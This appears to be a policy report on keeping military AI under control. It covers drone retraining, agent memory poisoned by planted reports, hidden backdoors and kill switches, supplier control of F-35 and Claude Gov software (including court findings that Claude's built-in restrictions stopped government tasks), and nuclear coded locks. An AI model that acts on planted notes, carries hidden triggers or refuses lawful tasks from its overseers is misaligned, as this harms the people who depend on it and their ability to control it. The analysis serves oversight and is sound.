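In on-platform learning, the drone's own computer runs the training steps. Training the invented drone's whole model would take about 24 GB of memory, as much as a full training checkpoint and six times the size of the model file it flies with. Designers would more likely freeze the main model and train an adapter, which would need about 24 MB if it had two million weights.

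The drone also needs correct answers to learn from. It can use the operator's marks, but he may be wrong or too busy to make any. If it learns from its own guesses instead, it can reinforce its mistakes. And each drone sees different things, so after a day of flying the air force could have 1,000 different models, none of which matches the approved hash.

Retraining at base avoids that. The drones record images, people label them, and the supplier trains a new model that goes through testing and signing like any other release. All 1,000 drones then carry the same new weights, and an inspector can check them against a new manifest. The drawback is a delay between the enemy's change and the fleet's response.

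### Changes that leave the weights alone

An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task in several steps, such as searching reports, drafting a plan and checking it. Many agents save notes and add them to the model's prompt in later sessions. They may also retrieve documents from a collection that grows every day. The notes and documents change the model's answers without changing the hash of its weights.

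Suppose an agent on the hypothetical planning server reads in March that enemy troops are using a warehouse, and saves a note. In May a relief agency takes over the building. The weights, system prompt and software all still match the manifest, but the agent finds its old note and proposes the warehouse as a target. An enemy could cause the same error by planting a false report where the agent will find it.

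Notes and documents are part of the configuration, but they are free text, so the authority can't approve them through a list of permitted values as it can with mission settings. It can't freeze them either, because a planning server has to take in new reports. It could require every note to name its source and expire after a set time. An officer could also review the notes, since people can read them, unlike weights. If the agent saves 50 notes a day and the officer spends two minutes on each, the review takes 100 minutes a day.

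For each answer, the server should sign a record that includes hashes of the notes and documents the model used. It must also keep the texts themselves, because an investigator can't recover a deleted note from its hash.

US rules give little guidance on such changes. The autonomous weapons directive, 3000.09, covers only weapon systems, and according to Just Security it is unclear whether agents that plan and carry out actions would count. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 has sections on security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents and on an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Such an inventory would reveal changes to an agent's memory only if it covered notes and document collections as well as models.

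### US rules on modified weapons

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. It requires a new senior review only if the weapon's algorithms, or other features that the earlier approval covered, differ substantially.

Taken literally, the testing rule would apply to every training step on a drone in flight, and nobody could do that testing. The rule fits retraining at base much better, but its most demanding provisions apply only when a change adds an operating state, such as "searching" or "attacking", or alters how the weapon moves between states. Retraining a detector can leave both unchanged, so those provisions would not apply even if the retrained detector mistook a lorry for a tank.

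The directive doesn't define "algorithms" in its rule on senior review, so it is unclear whether routine retraining can trigger a review. If the word means only the model's design and training method, it never does. If it includes the weights, every retraining is a change, and somebody has to decide whether it is substantial. The invented fleet would avoid the question as long as its drones always need the operator's consent, which exempts them from senior review.

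Before the department revised the directive, Gregory Allen raised this problem in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He warned that repeating the senior review after each retraining could make a formidable barrier insurmountable. He proposed that the officials instead approve the process for producing training data and the procedures for testing each update, and list the new features that would trigger another review. The 2023 text adopted a general test of substantial difference instead of such a list.

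The update the White House ordered in June 2026 was due by 3 September. Just Security still described it as pending in late July, and there seems to be no public report since then that the department has issued it.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that when the department waives the review in an urgent case, it must now notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, giving its reasons and the waiver's expected duration. They recommend also requiring an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected. Otherwise, a weapon could be retrained many times under a waiver that Congress believed was temporary.

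### What the Senate proposes

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed on 8 June 2026, proposes a more detailed scheme. A verification would be valid for three years, after which the weapon would need a new review as if it had never been in service. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would also count as verified. The bill's requirements for testing after changes repeat the directive's almost word for word.

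The bill would reduce the number of officials who decide from three to one, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The Under Secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review during a conflict, and the bill sets no clear limit on how long the waiver could last. The bill also covers AI capabilities that aren't weapons, such as the planning server, though an exception for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" might exclude many of them.

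The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill largely tracks this text, according to the Arms Control Association. It adds a repository of failures and near misses, and would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. These records would help an investigator trace a bad strike to a particular retraining. The association's account doesn't mention the three-year limit or the rule on variants, so it is unclear whether the committee kept either. The association also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office, which would have to supervise the tests, by two-thirds.

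The bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that an attempt to open debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), published on 15 October, compares a bill that the full House had passed with a Senate text that was still the committee's version. Basumallik and colleagues describe an earlier House draft that was looser and required the department to update its own policy within a year. The final law could therefore omit the Senate's rules on change.

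### When a retrained model is "substantially similar"

The Coons-Reed bill doesn't define the phrase, and comparing weights wouldn't settle it. The toy detector's weights changed by less than 0.06, yet it began classifying the lorry as a target. Conversely, a supplier who trains the same design twice from different random starting points gets two models with very different weights that may behave much alike.

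Overall accuracy is also a poor measure. Two models can each classify 95% of images correctly but get different ones wrong, so a retrained model could keep its score while starting to classify ambulances as targets. Testers should look for images that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose testers show both versions 3,000 random images of civilian vehicles and find no new errors. They can then be 95% confident that the new version wrongly flags fewer than about one in 1,000 of the vehicles that the old one handled correctly. If each of the 1,000 drones sees 100 such vehicles a day, that still allows up to about 100 new false alarms a day across the fleet. Whether that is "substantially similar" depends on whether an operator checks the alarms. An operator who examines each one might catch most of the errors, but a drone without an operator would attack the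 vehicles.

The bill also leaves open whether similarity carries over from one version to the next. If the air force retrains every week for three years, it produces about 156 versions. Suppose each new version has a 0.5% chance of changing the answer on any given image. Each version is then very close to the one before, but the chance that an image's answer has changed at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁵⁶, or about 54%. A literal reading offers some protection, because the text requires similarity to a weapon that officials verified, not to last week's variant. The law should state this explicitly, and that a variant expires on the same date as the original.

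The safest course is to define what counts as an approved change before any retraining. In the original approval, the authority could name the permitted model design, data sources and target types, and set the maximum number of new errors for each kind of protected object. Independent testers would keep the test images secret and replace some of them for each test, because a supplier who knew the images could train the model to pass.

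### Four ways to handle learning

| Design | What changes between releases | What an inspector can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Nothing | The drone matches the approved hash | The model falls behind the enemy |
| Collect data, retrain and approve again | Nothing | The drone matches the newest approved hash | Each response takes days |
| Learning in a small component | The component, within fixed limits | Everything else matches, including the code that enforces the limits | It can correct only small errors |
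| Hash-chained learning | The weights or an adapter | Which learned state the drone had at a given time | Nobody approved that state before use |

A limit on a small component can give a firm guarantee. Suppose the frozen detector produces a score *s*, the learned component suggests a correction *a*, and fixed code restricts the correction to at most 0.02 in either direction:

$$\text{final score} = s + \max(-0.02,\ \min(0.02,\ a))$$

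At a threshold of 0.85, no object that the frozen model scores below 0.83, such as the lorry at 0.81, can become a target, whatever the component learns. Testers need to examine only the objects that score between 0.83 and 0.85, rather than every possible learned state. But the cold tank's score of 0.41 can't rise above 0.43, so the drone never learns to recognise it.

This method works only where the limit applies directly to the result. If the learned component adjusts the camera image before it reaches the detector, a small change to the image could cause a large change in the score. Learning is easier to contain in functions with no role in targeting. A radio that learns which frequencies the enemy is jamming can't select a target, provided it runs on a separate processor.

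To keep a hash-chained record, the drone adds the hash of its new state to the record after each update, just as measured boot extends a register, and its security chip signs the result. The record does not limit what the drone learns.

In the toy arithmetic, which keeps only the last two digits of each result, the chain starts from the approved release's root, 30. If Monday's learned state has hash 18, the entry is 3 × 30 + 7 × 18 = 216, which becomes 16. If Tuesday's has hash 52, the next entry is 3 × 16 + 7 × 52 = 412, which becomes 12. If someone later substitutes a Monday state with hash 19, the entries become 23 and 33, and 33 doesn't match the signed 12.

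The record is much more useful if the drone also saves its training examples and random seeds. An auditor can then repeat an update on the same type of computer and confirm that those examples produced that state. Saving the full 4 GB of weights from every drone once a day would take 4 TB of storage a day, whereas saving only the 8 MB of adapter weights from each would take 8 GB. After a bad strike, investigators could find the update that caused it. But the chain records harmful and useful updates alike, so it would not have prevented the strike.

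### How medicine and aviation handle change

Medical device regulators already use something close to Allen's proposal. In December 2022, Congress authorised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but needs one for anything outside the plan.

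For the invented fleet, a plan could permit retraining on new images of the six approved vehicle types, with a fixed limit on new errors. Adding a seventh type would require a full review. The senior officials would approve the plan once, and the five signing bodies would still check and sign every new file. A military plan needs stricter testing than a medical one because an opponent may try to corrupt the training data, a threat hospitals don't usually face. The FDA also relies heavily on the manufacturer to test each planned change, but a weapons supplier under pressure to deliver is poorly placed to judge its own product.

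Civil aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap makes a similar distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Airlines can still collect data in flight for the next version. Freezing each approved version while collecting data for the next suits the drones' targeting model well, though aircraft makers can usually wait longer for an update than an army at war can.

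### Adapting to the enemy or keeping to a fixed version

The argument for adaptation is that a frozen model does not stay as good as it was in testing. Suppose the detector finds 90% of tanks when the authority approves it, and loses five percentage points a week as enemy crews learn to hide from it. After six weeks it finds 60%. The hash still matches, but the test results no longer describe how the drone performs in battle. The model may also endanger civilians by mistaking a type of bus it has never seen for a military vehicle. A fixed version also gives all 1,000 drones the same blind spot, so an enemy who captures one can learn how to evade the rest.

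The Pentagon's leaders accept much of this reasoning. According to Vincent, part of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to "operationalize adaptation". Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They also note that a framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models isn't due until June 2027, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. Soldiers may die if approving a change takes longer than the enemy needs to adapt.

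The first argument for fixed versions is legal. Lawyers, testers and commanders can answer for a weapon only if they had some way of knowing how it would behave. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules after testing would have great difficulty meeting that standard. The commander who launches it can't rely on the test results. A record of each learned state doesn't help, because the standard requires the commander to foresee the effects before using the weapon.

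Learning also lets attackers corrupt a model through its training data, which signatures don't prevent. An enemy could paint tanks to look like ambulances, let the drones learn from them, and film the drones attacking real ambulances. A commander planning a coup could run exercises in which operators mark the national guard's vehicles as targets. He would need only obedient operators, whereas altering a model with frozen weights would require approval from the signing bodies. The resulting mismatches with the approved weights would look like ordinary learning.

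The air force can get most of the benefits of adaptation without having the drone train itself. If it takes a day to collect and label images, a day to retrain, a day to test and two days to obtain signatures, a new release is ready in five days. In the camouflage example, that delay lowers the detection rate by less than four percentage points. On-platform learning is worth its risks only against an enemy who changes in less than five days, and crews can respond to many of those changes with a new radio setting or mission file within the approved ranges.

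For the invented fleet, the air force should therefore freeze the targeting weights, retrain them at base under an approved plan, and limit learning in flight to functions such as the radio. If the enemy defeats a release within hours, operators can aim by hand until the next one arrives. Aiming by hand would be slow and expose more operators to attack, so the air force would have good reason to pay for more testers and faster retraining.

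## When the supplier controls the software

An air force can freeze its weights and retrain them at base only if it has the files and the right to change them, and many buyers have neither. The supplier may keep the source code, the training data, or the tools for making a new release. It may be able to change what the buyer's weapons do, and it can stop helping the buyer update them. Hash checks give the buyer some protection against unannounced changes, but they don't help if the supplier withdraws support.

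The best-documented disputes are over the F-35 fighter, where allied governments depend on the United States, and Claude, where the Pentagon depended on a company, Anthropic.

### Who holds the F-35's source code

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 for the United States and nearly 20 other countries. The aircraft runs more than 8 million lines of code, and the American side keeps the source code.

Britain, the largest foreign partner, tried to change that in 2006. Its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told US senators in March that Britain might not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and modify its jets independently. In May, George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty", meaning that it could use, maintain and upgrade its own jets. Britain signed the next programme agreement that December. But the announcement didn't promise the source code.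 In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, said that no partner would get it and that an American facility would write and distribute the upgrades.

Israel negotiated more freedom to modify the F-35's software than any other buyer. Its F-35I runs Israeli command and electronic warfare software on top of the American software, and it has its own aircraft for testing changes. Israel doesn't appear to have the full source code, which it would need to rebuild the American software.

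### Threat files built in Florida

The F-35 identifies threats using mission data files, which describe the radars it may meet in a region, much as the invented drone's target library describes vehicles. Specialists build these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Australia and Britain share one laboratory there, and Norway and Italy share another. This gives the four countries a say in their own files, though they still work with American tools on an American base.

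A buyer can check that a file arrived intact. If Eglin signs the file and sends its hash by a separate route, a technician in Norway can confirm that she is loading exactly what Eglin sent. But she can't learn from the hash what the aircraft will do with the file. In 2022, American F-35s flying near Ukraine failed to identify an SA-20 air-defence system that intelligence had already located. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew the missions, later suggested that the SA-20 was using a mode nobody had seen before, which could have caused the failure even if every file on the jets matched its hash.

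To learn what a file does, the buyer has to play radar signals to the aircraft's electronics and see which ones they identify. Like other output tests, this covers only the inputs the tester has. If the seller deliberately left out one radar, the buyer would notice only if they had a recording of its signal.

### What the logistics network carries

The F-35 also depends on a computer network on the ground, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which tracks parts, maintenance, training and flying hours, and helps crews plan missions. Each country's data pass through a national gateway to a hub that Lockheed runs in Fort Worth, Texas. In 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which it has introduced in stages.

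Several partners objected that ALIS sent too much information to the United States, and the programme developed a filter that lets each country withhold some of it. In 2016, federal auditors at GAO warned that ALIS had no backup for its central equipment, so one failure could affect the whole fleet.

In 2020 the auditors reported that missing or wrong electronic records for spare parts often led ALIS to list an aircraft as unfit to fly when it was ready. Some squadron leaders accepted the risk and flew anyway, so an ALIS warning doesn't lock the aircraft. But a squadron that lost the network altogether would also lose its parts orders and maintenance records, and would find it harder each week to know which jets were safe.

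### The "kill switch" argument

In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether it could also switch off their F-35s. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German defence electronics company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour. He said blocking the mission planning system would be easier and would ground the aircraft.

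The F-35 programme office replied that no kill switch exists. Lockheed said it gives customers all the infrastructure and data they need to sustain their aircraft. Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said the F-35 is not remotely controlled, and the Swiss defence ministry issued a similar denial.

Nobody has produced public evidence of a kill switch, and building one would be risky, because an enemy who discovered it could ground the American fleet too. However, the buyers can't confirm the denials. A dormant instruction that waits for a date or a radio signal would be part of the genuine software, so it would pass every hash check. To rule it out, the buyers would need the source code, a way to rebuild the program from it, and an extensive review of the code.

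| Question | Can a foreign buyer check it? |
|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier sent? | Yes, with a hash or signature |
| Does the file describe threats correctly? | Partly, by testing against signals the buyer has recorded |
| Does the software contain a hidden way to disable the aircraft? | Not without the source code and an independent build |
| Will updates and parts keep coming? | No, because this depends on future political decisions |

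Loss of support is the better-founded worry because a supplier can withdraw support openly, without any hidden code. An F-35 that receives no new mission data can still take off the next morning, but it gradually stops recognising what the enemy is using. The invented fleet's frozen detector would decline in the same way, even though its hashes would still match.

Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a radio podcast in February 2026 that the F-35 would remain better than other fighters even without upgrades, and that its owners could "jailbreak" it like an iPhone. He gave no technical details, so it is hard to judge whether the Netherlands could do it. Doing so would require defeating whatever checks keep unapproved software off the aircraft, and those checks also keep out an enemy's software. The Dutch would then need their own manifest, signing keys and test programme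 to tell their own modified jets from tampered ones.

### A limit on Ukraine's rocket launchers

The United States has reportedly sent an ally weapons with a built-in limit. In December 2022, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed US officials, that the Pentagon had secretly altered the hardware and software of the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles such as ATACMS. Washington feared that Ukraine would use such missiles to strike Russian territory. Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023, so if the report is right, the limit was reversible or didn't apply to every launcher Ukraine had by then.

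A Ukrainian inspector who compared a launcher's software with hashes from the Pentagon would have found a match, because the Pentagon had approved the altered version for Ukraine. She might have learned more by comparing hashes with Poland or Romania, which also bought HIMARS. If Ukraine's software had the same release number as another buyer's but a different hash, at least one of the two countries had a special version. Buyers of the same weapon could share hashes of their common software to detect such versions, much as a transparency log exposes a release signed for only 30 drones. This wouldn't work for files that are meant to differ by country, such as F-35 mission data.

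### What the Pentagon feared from Anthropic

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the customer that feared losing control was a government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The contract terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made the designation formal in early March under two laws.

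Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote the four-page risk assessment. He argued that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that the company had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation and had asked for a role in approving operations. He later said that the claim about approval referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line.

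Michael was also negotiating the contract, which is the same conflict of interest that arises when an air force runs the only verifier for its own drones. The Pentagon's regulations assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, and the district court found that the Pentagon had broken them.

### The district court's findings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Two of the company's executives had described in sworn statements how it supplies Claude Gov, and the district court found the main points undisputed:

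- Anthropic hands the model over to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and afterwards can't access it, change it or shut it down.
- A deployed model is static. It doesn't learn or degrade, and an update means replacing it with a newly trained model.
- The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of other models and people.
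- Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor inside Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't intervene and doesn't send the scores to the company.
- The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

The government's argument changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. They also said real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

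Judge Lin rejected the poisoning argument for several reasons. The risk applies to any supplier of opaque software, not just Anthropic. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model and had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden flaw. She also held that the law at issue, section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, is aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She concluded that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the Pentagon had neither given the company a chance to respond beforehand nor properly considered milder measures.

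The finding on access is strong as law but somewhat weaker as engineering evidence. "Undisputed" means the government chose not to contest the executives' statements, even though it ran the systems and had strong reason to look for a counterexample. The order doesn't describe any measurement of the weights in service. The testing evidence is also limited, because tests can miss a secret trigger. The government's general worry about new versions was therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

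Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the parallel case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a different objection, that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty can exist even if the supplier has no technical control, since it can sue over a breach or decline to supply the next version.

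### Why the appeals court disagreed

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, which included Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The 2018 law is broader. As Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains, the majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person", hostile or not, may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, ordinary safety training counts as manipulation if it leads the model to refuse a task.

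The majority also relied on its finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks requested by government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The district court had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and treated it as minor. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations.

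Anthropic told the court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon does need updates over a few years, but it could keep a tested version while it examined the next one. The majority didn't require the Pentagon to look for such a compromise, and accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

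Henderson objected that the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", point to deliberate deception. She argued that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

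The rulings are legally compatible because they interpret different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts differ more in how far they trust the government's judgment. *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the label.

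### Hashes and attestation in the case

Judge Lin's 59-page order never mentions hashing or attestation, and neither does Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the appeals opinion. The argument over access rested on sworn statements, contract terms and descriptions of testing, although technical records could have settled part of it.

| The Pentagon's concern | What hashing and attestation could add |
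|---|---|
| Anthropic changes the model during an operation | Strong evidence either way, if the Pentagon measures the weights in use and runs the verifier |
| Anthropic hides something in the next version | Only that the version is new, so the Pentagon needs training records and tests |
| The approved model refuses a lawful task | Nothing, because every exact copy has the same built-in restrictions |
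| Anthropic declines to supply another version | Nothing |

A daily log of signed hashes from the Pentagon's own servers would have been better evidence on the first point than anyone's statement. It would not have changed the appeals court's decision, which was based on refusals and future versions. Refusals are easier to handle than poisoning because testers can try the intended tasks before approval and reject a model that won't do them.

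### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the defense secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law is in force, but the designation under section 3252 is not.

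Michael said on 10 September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other suppliers, including everything on the Maven targeting platform (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. The Pentagon had ordered the removal in early March, so the change took more than six months, even though several rival companies were ready to step in and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. A buyer whose supplier left in anger, or whose supplier's government banned further exports, would probably need longer.

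### Ways for a buyer to keep control

Suppose the invented air force buys its drone software from a company in another country. It could ask for any of five protections.

| Remedy | What the buyer gains | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Escrowed source code | The means to maintain the software if the supplier stops | An old or incomplete deposit |
| Buyer-held signing keys | No new release without the buyer's consent | Code hidden in a release the buyer signs |
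| Joint laboratory | Staff who understand the software and can examine it | The supplier or host country can end access |
| Independent build | Proof that the examined source produced the program | Needs the source, and costs far more for weights |
| Open-weight model | A copy that nobody can take back | Unknown training, and the enemy can study it too |

Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its source code with a neutral holder, who gives it to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy or an end to support. For the drones, the deposit would also need the weights, the training data and code, and the exact versions of every tool. Otherwise the air force could keep flying the current model but couldn't retrain it. The holder should build the software from each deposit and compare its hash with that of the version on the drones, because a missing library found this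 way is easy to fix while the supplier is still cooperating. The holder should also be outside the supplier's country, whose government could forbid handing over the deposit. Even a complete deposit is of limited use to an air force without engineers who know the software.

Signing keys determine who can install a change. If the drone accepts the supplier's signature alone, the supplier can install anything. If it requires signatures from both supplier and buyer, neither can act alone, but the supplier can block an urgent repair by refusing to sign. If the buyer's signature is enough, the supplier can't block repairs, but no one outside the buyer can block an unlawful version ordered by a minister. The rule suggested earlier for the fleet, which requires the inspectorate's signature plus any two of the other four, avoids most of these problems. The developer holds only one of the five keys,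 so it can't install a release alone or block one. The air force has to confirm that the start-up code accepts only those five public keys, because a supplier could add a sixth for itself.

Joint laboratories give a buyer early access to the software and people who know how to use it, as the F-35 laboratories at Eglin do for mission data. Britain tried a stronger version in telecommunications. The Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where British staff with security clearances examined its source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because Huawei's builds weren't reproducible. The staff therefore couldn't confirm that the source code they had read was the source of the software running in British networks. A right to read source code gives a buyer much less assurance without a right to build it and compare the result with the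 software in use.

An independent build would provide that missing proof for the drone's ordinary programs. To get it for the weights, the air force would have to rerun the training with the supplier's data. A supplier of a large language model is unlikely to share its data, and few governments could afford to rerun the training.

The air force can keep a copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, adapt it and sign it with its own keys. No supplier can withdraw or replace that copy. But publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, so a hidden loyalty could be present from the start. An enemy can also download the same model and look for paint patterns that fool it, without capturing a drone. Retraining on secret images would make the enemy's results less reliable, though some weaknesses of the original model would probably remain.

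For the invented fleet, the air force should require the signing rule and a tested escrow deposit for every release. It should also run the planning model on its own servers, because a supplier hosting the model could replace it or switch it off regardless of which keys the drones accepted. Finally, the air force should pay a second company to keep a rival detector ready, since only this measure would shorten the gap if support ended suddenly.

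Suppliers have reason to resist handing over source code and training data, which are often their most valuable property. A company that shares them may also be blamed for a fault the buyer introduced. A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. Britain won its promise of operational sovereignty while it could still threaten to leave the F-35 programme. The Dutch were discussing jailbreaks after their jets had entered service.

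## What nuclear weapons practice offers

A contract can give an air force the right keys and source code, but crews still have to use them properly for decades. Nuclear forces have the longest experience of that problem, and the United States has published many of its rules. The Pentagon calls the combined practice of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorised control nuclear surety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards, which require measures to prevent:

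- a nuclear explosion when a weapon is in an accident or an aircraft jettisons it
- deliberate arming, launch or release without a valid order
- inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions or in a credible accident
- unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

The reference to digital means is new. Before this reissue, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

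### Always and never

All four standards are about prevention, but a nuclear weapon must also work when the president orders its use. Specialists call these two demands "always and never". The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* covers both, requiring measures that "ensure authorized use when directed by proper authority" and protect against deliberate unauthorised acts.

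The demands conflict even in a simple circuit. Suppose a switch fails to close on command one time in 100 and closes by accident one time in 1,000.

| Circuit | Fails when ordered | Completes by accident |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two switches, both must close | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two switches, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Nuclear designers generally accept the drawback in the middle row because a commander can make up for some unreliability by assigning a second weapon to a target, but nobody can undo an accidental explosion. The designer of a warship's missile defence might reasonably choose differently.

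### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe, where small American detachments guarded bombs and missiles that allied forces would have delivered.

1. In storage, the lock interrupts the weapon's arming circuit, so the weapon can't produce a nuclear explosion even if someone steals it and drops it.
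2. If the president orders an attack, higher command sends the crew the unlocking code.
3. The crew enters the code from the cockpit or a portable controller. If it matches, the lock completes its part of the circuit.
4. The crew must still arm and release the weapon in the usual way.

The earliest codes had four digits. A thief who could try one every 5 seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 14 hours. Later locks use six or twelve digits and shut down after a few wrong entries, and the weapon then needs specialist repair. The permitted number of tries is secret. If it were ten, a thief's chance would be 1 in 100,000 with six digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. But a saboteur can quickly disable a weapon by entering wrong codes, so the limit is another case where preventing unauthorized use ("never") makes a weapon less certain to work when ordered ("always").

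The National Security Agency produces the unlock codes, and senior commands keep them. Crews don't hold them in peacetime. Some locks accept several codes, so a command can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Teams change the codes periodically, using equipment that keeps the new codes encrypted. A joint technical manual, TP 50-2, sets the detailed procedures, according to the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

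The US Navy long kept permissive action links (PALs) off its submarine missiles, because a submarine that lost contact might never receive the unlock code. Since the 1990s, its crews have reportedly needed a code sent from outside the submarine to open a safe that holds a launch key.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Minuteman missiles in their silos have a separate coded lock on launch. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of US nuclear command arrangements, wrote that Strategic Air Command kept the code set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. By his account, the launch checklist required crews to confirm that the panel showed only zeros.

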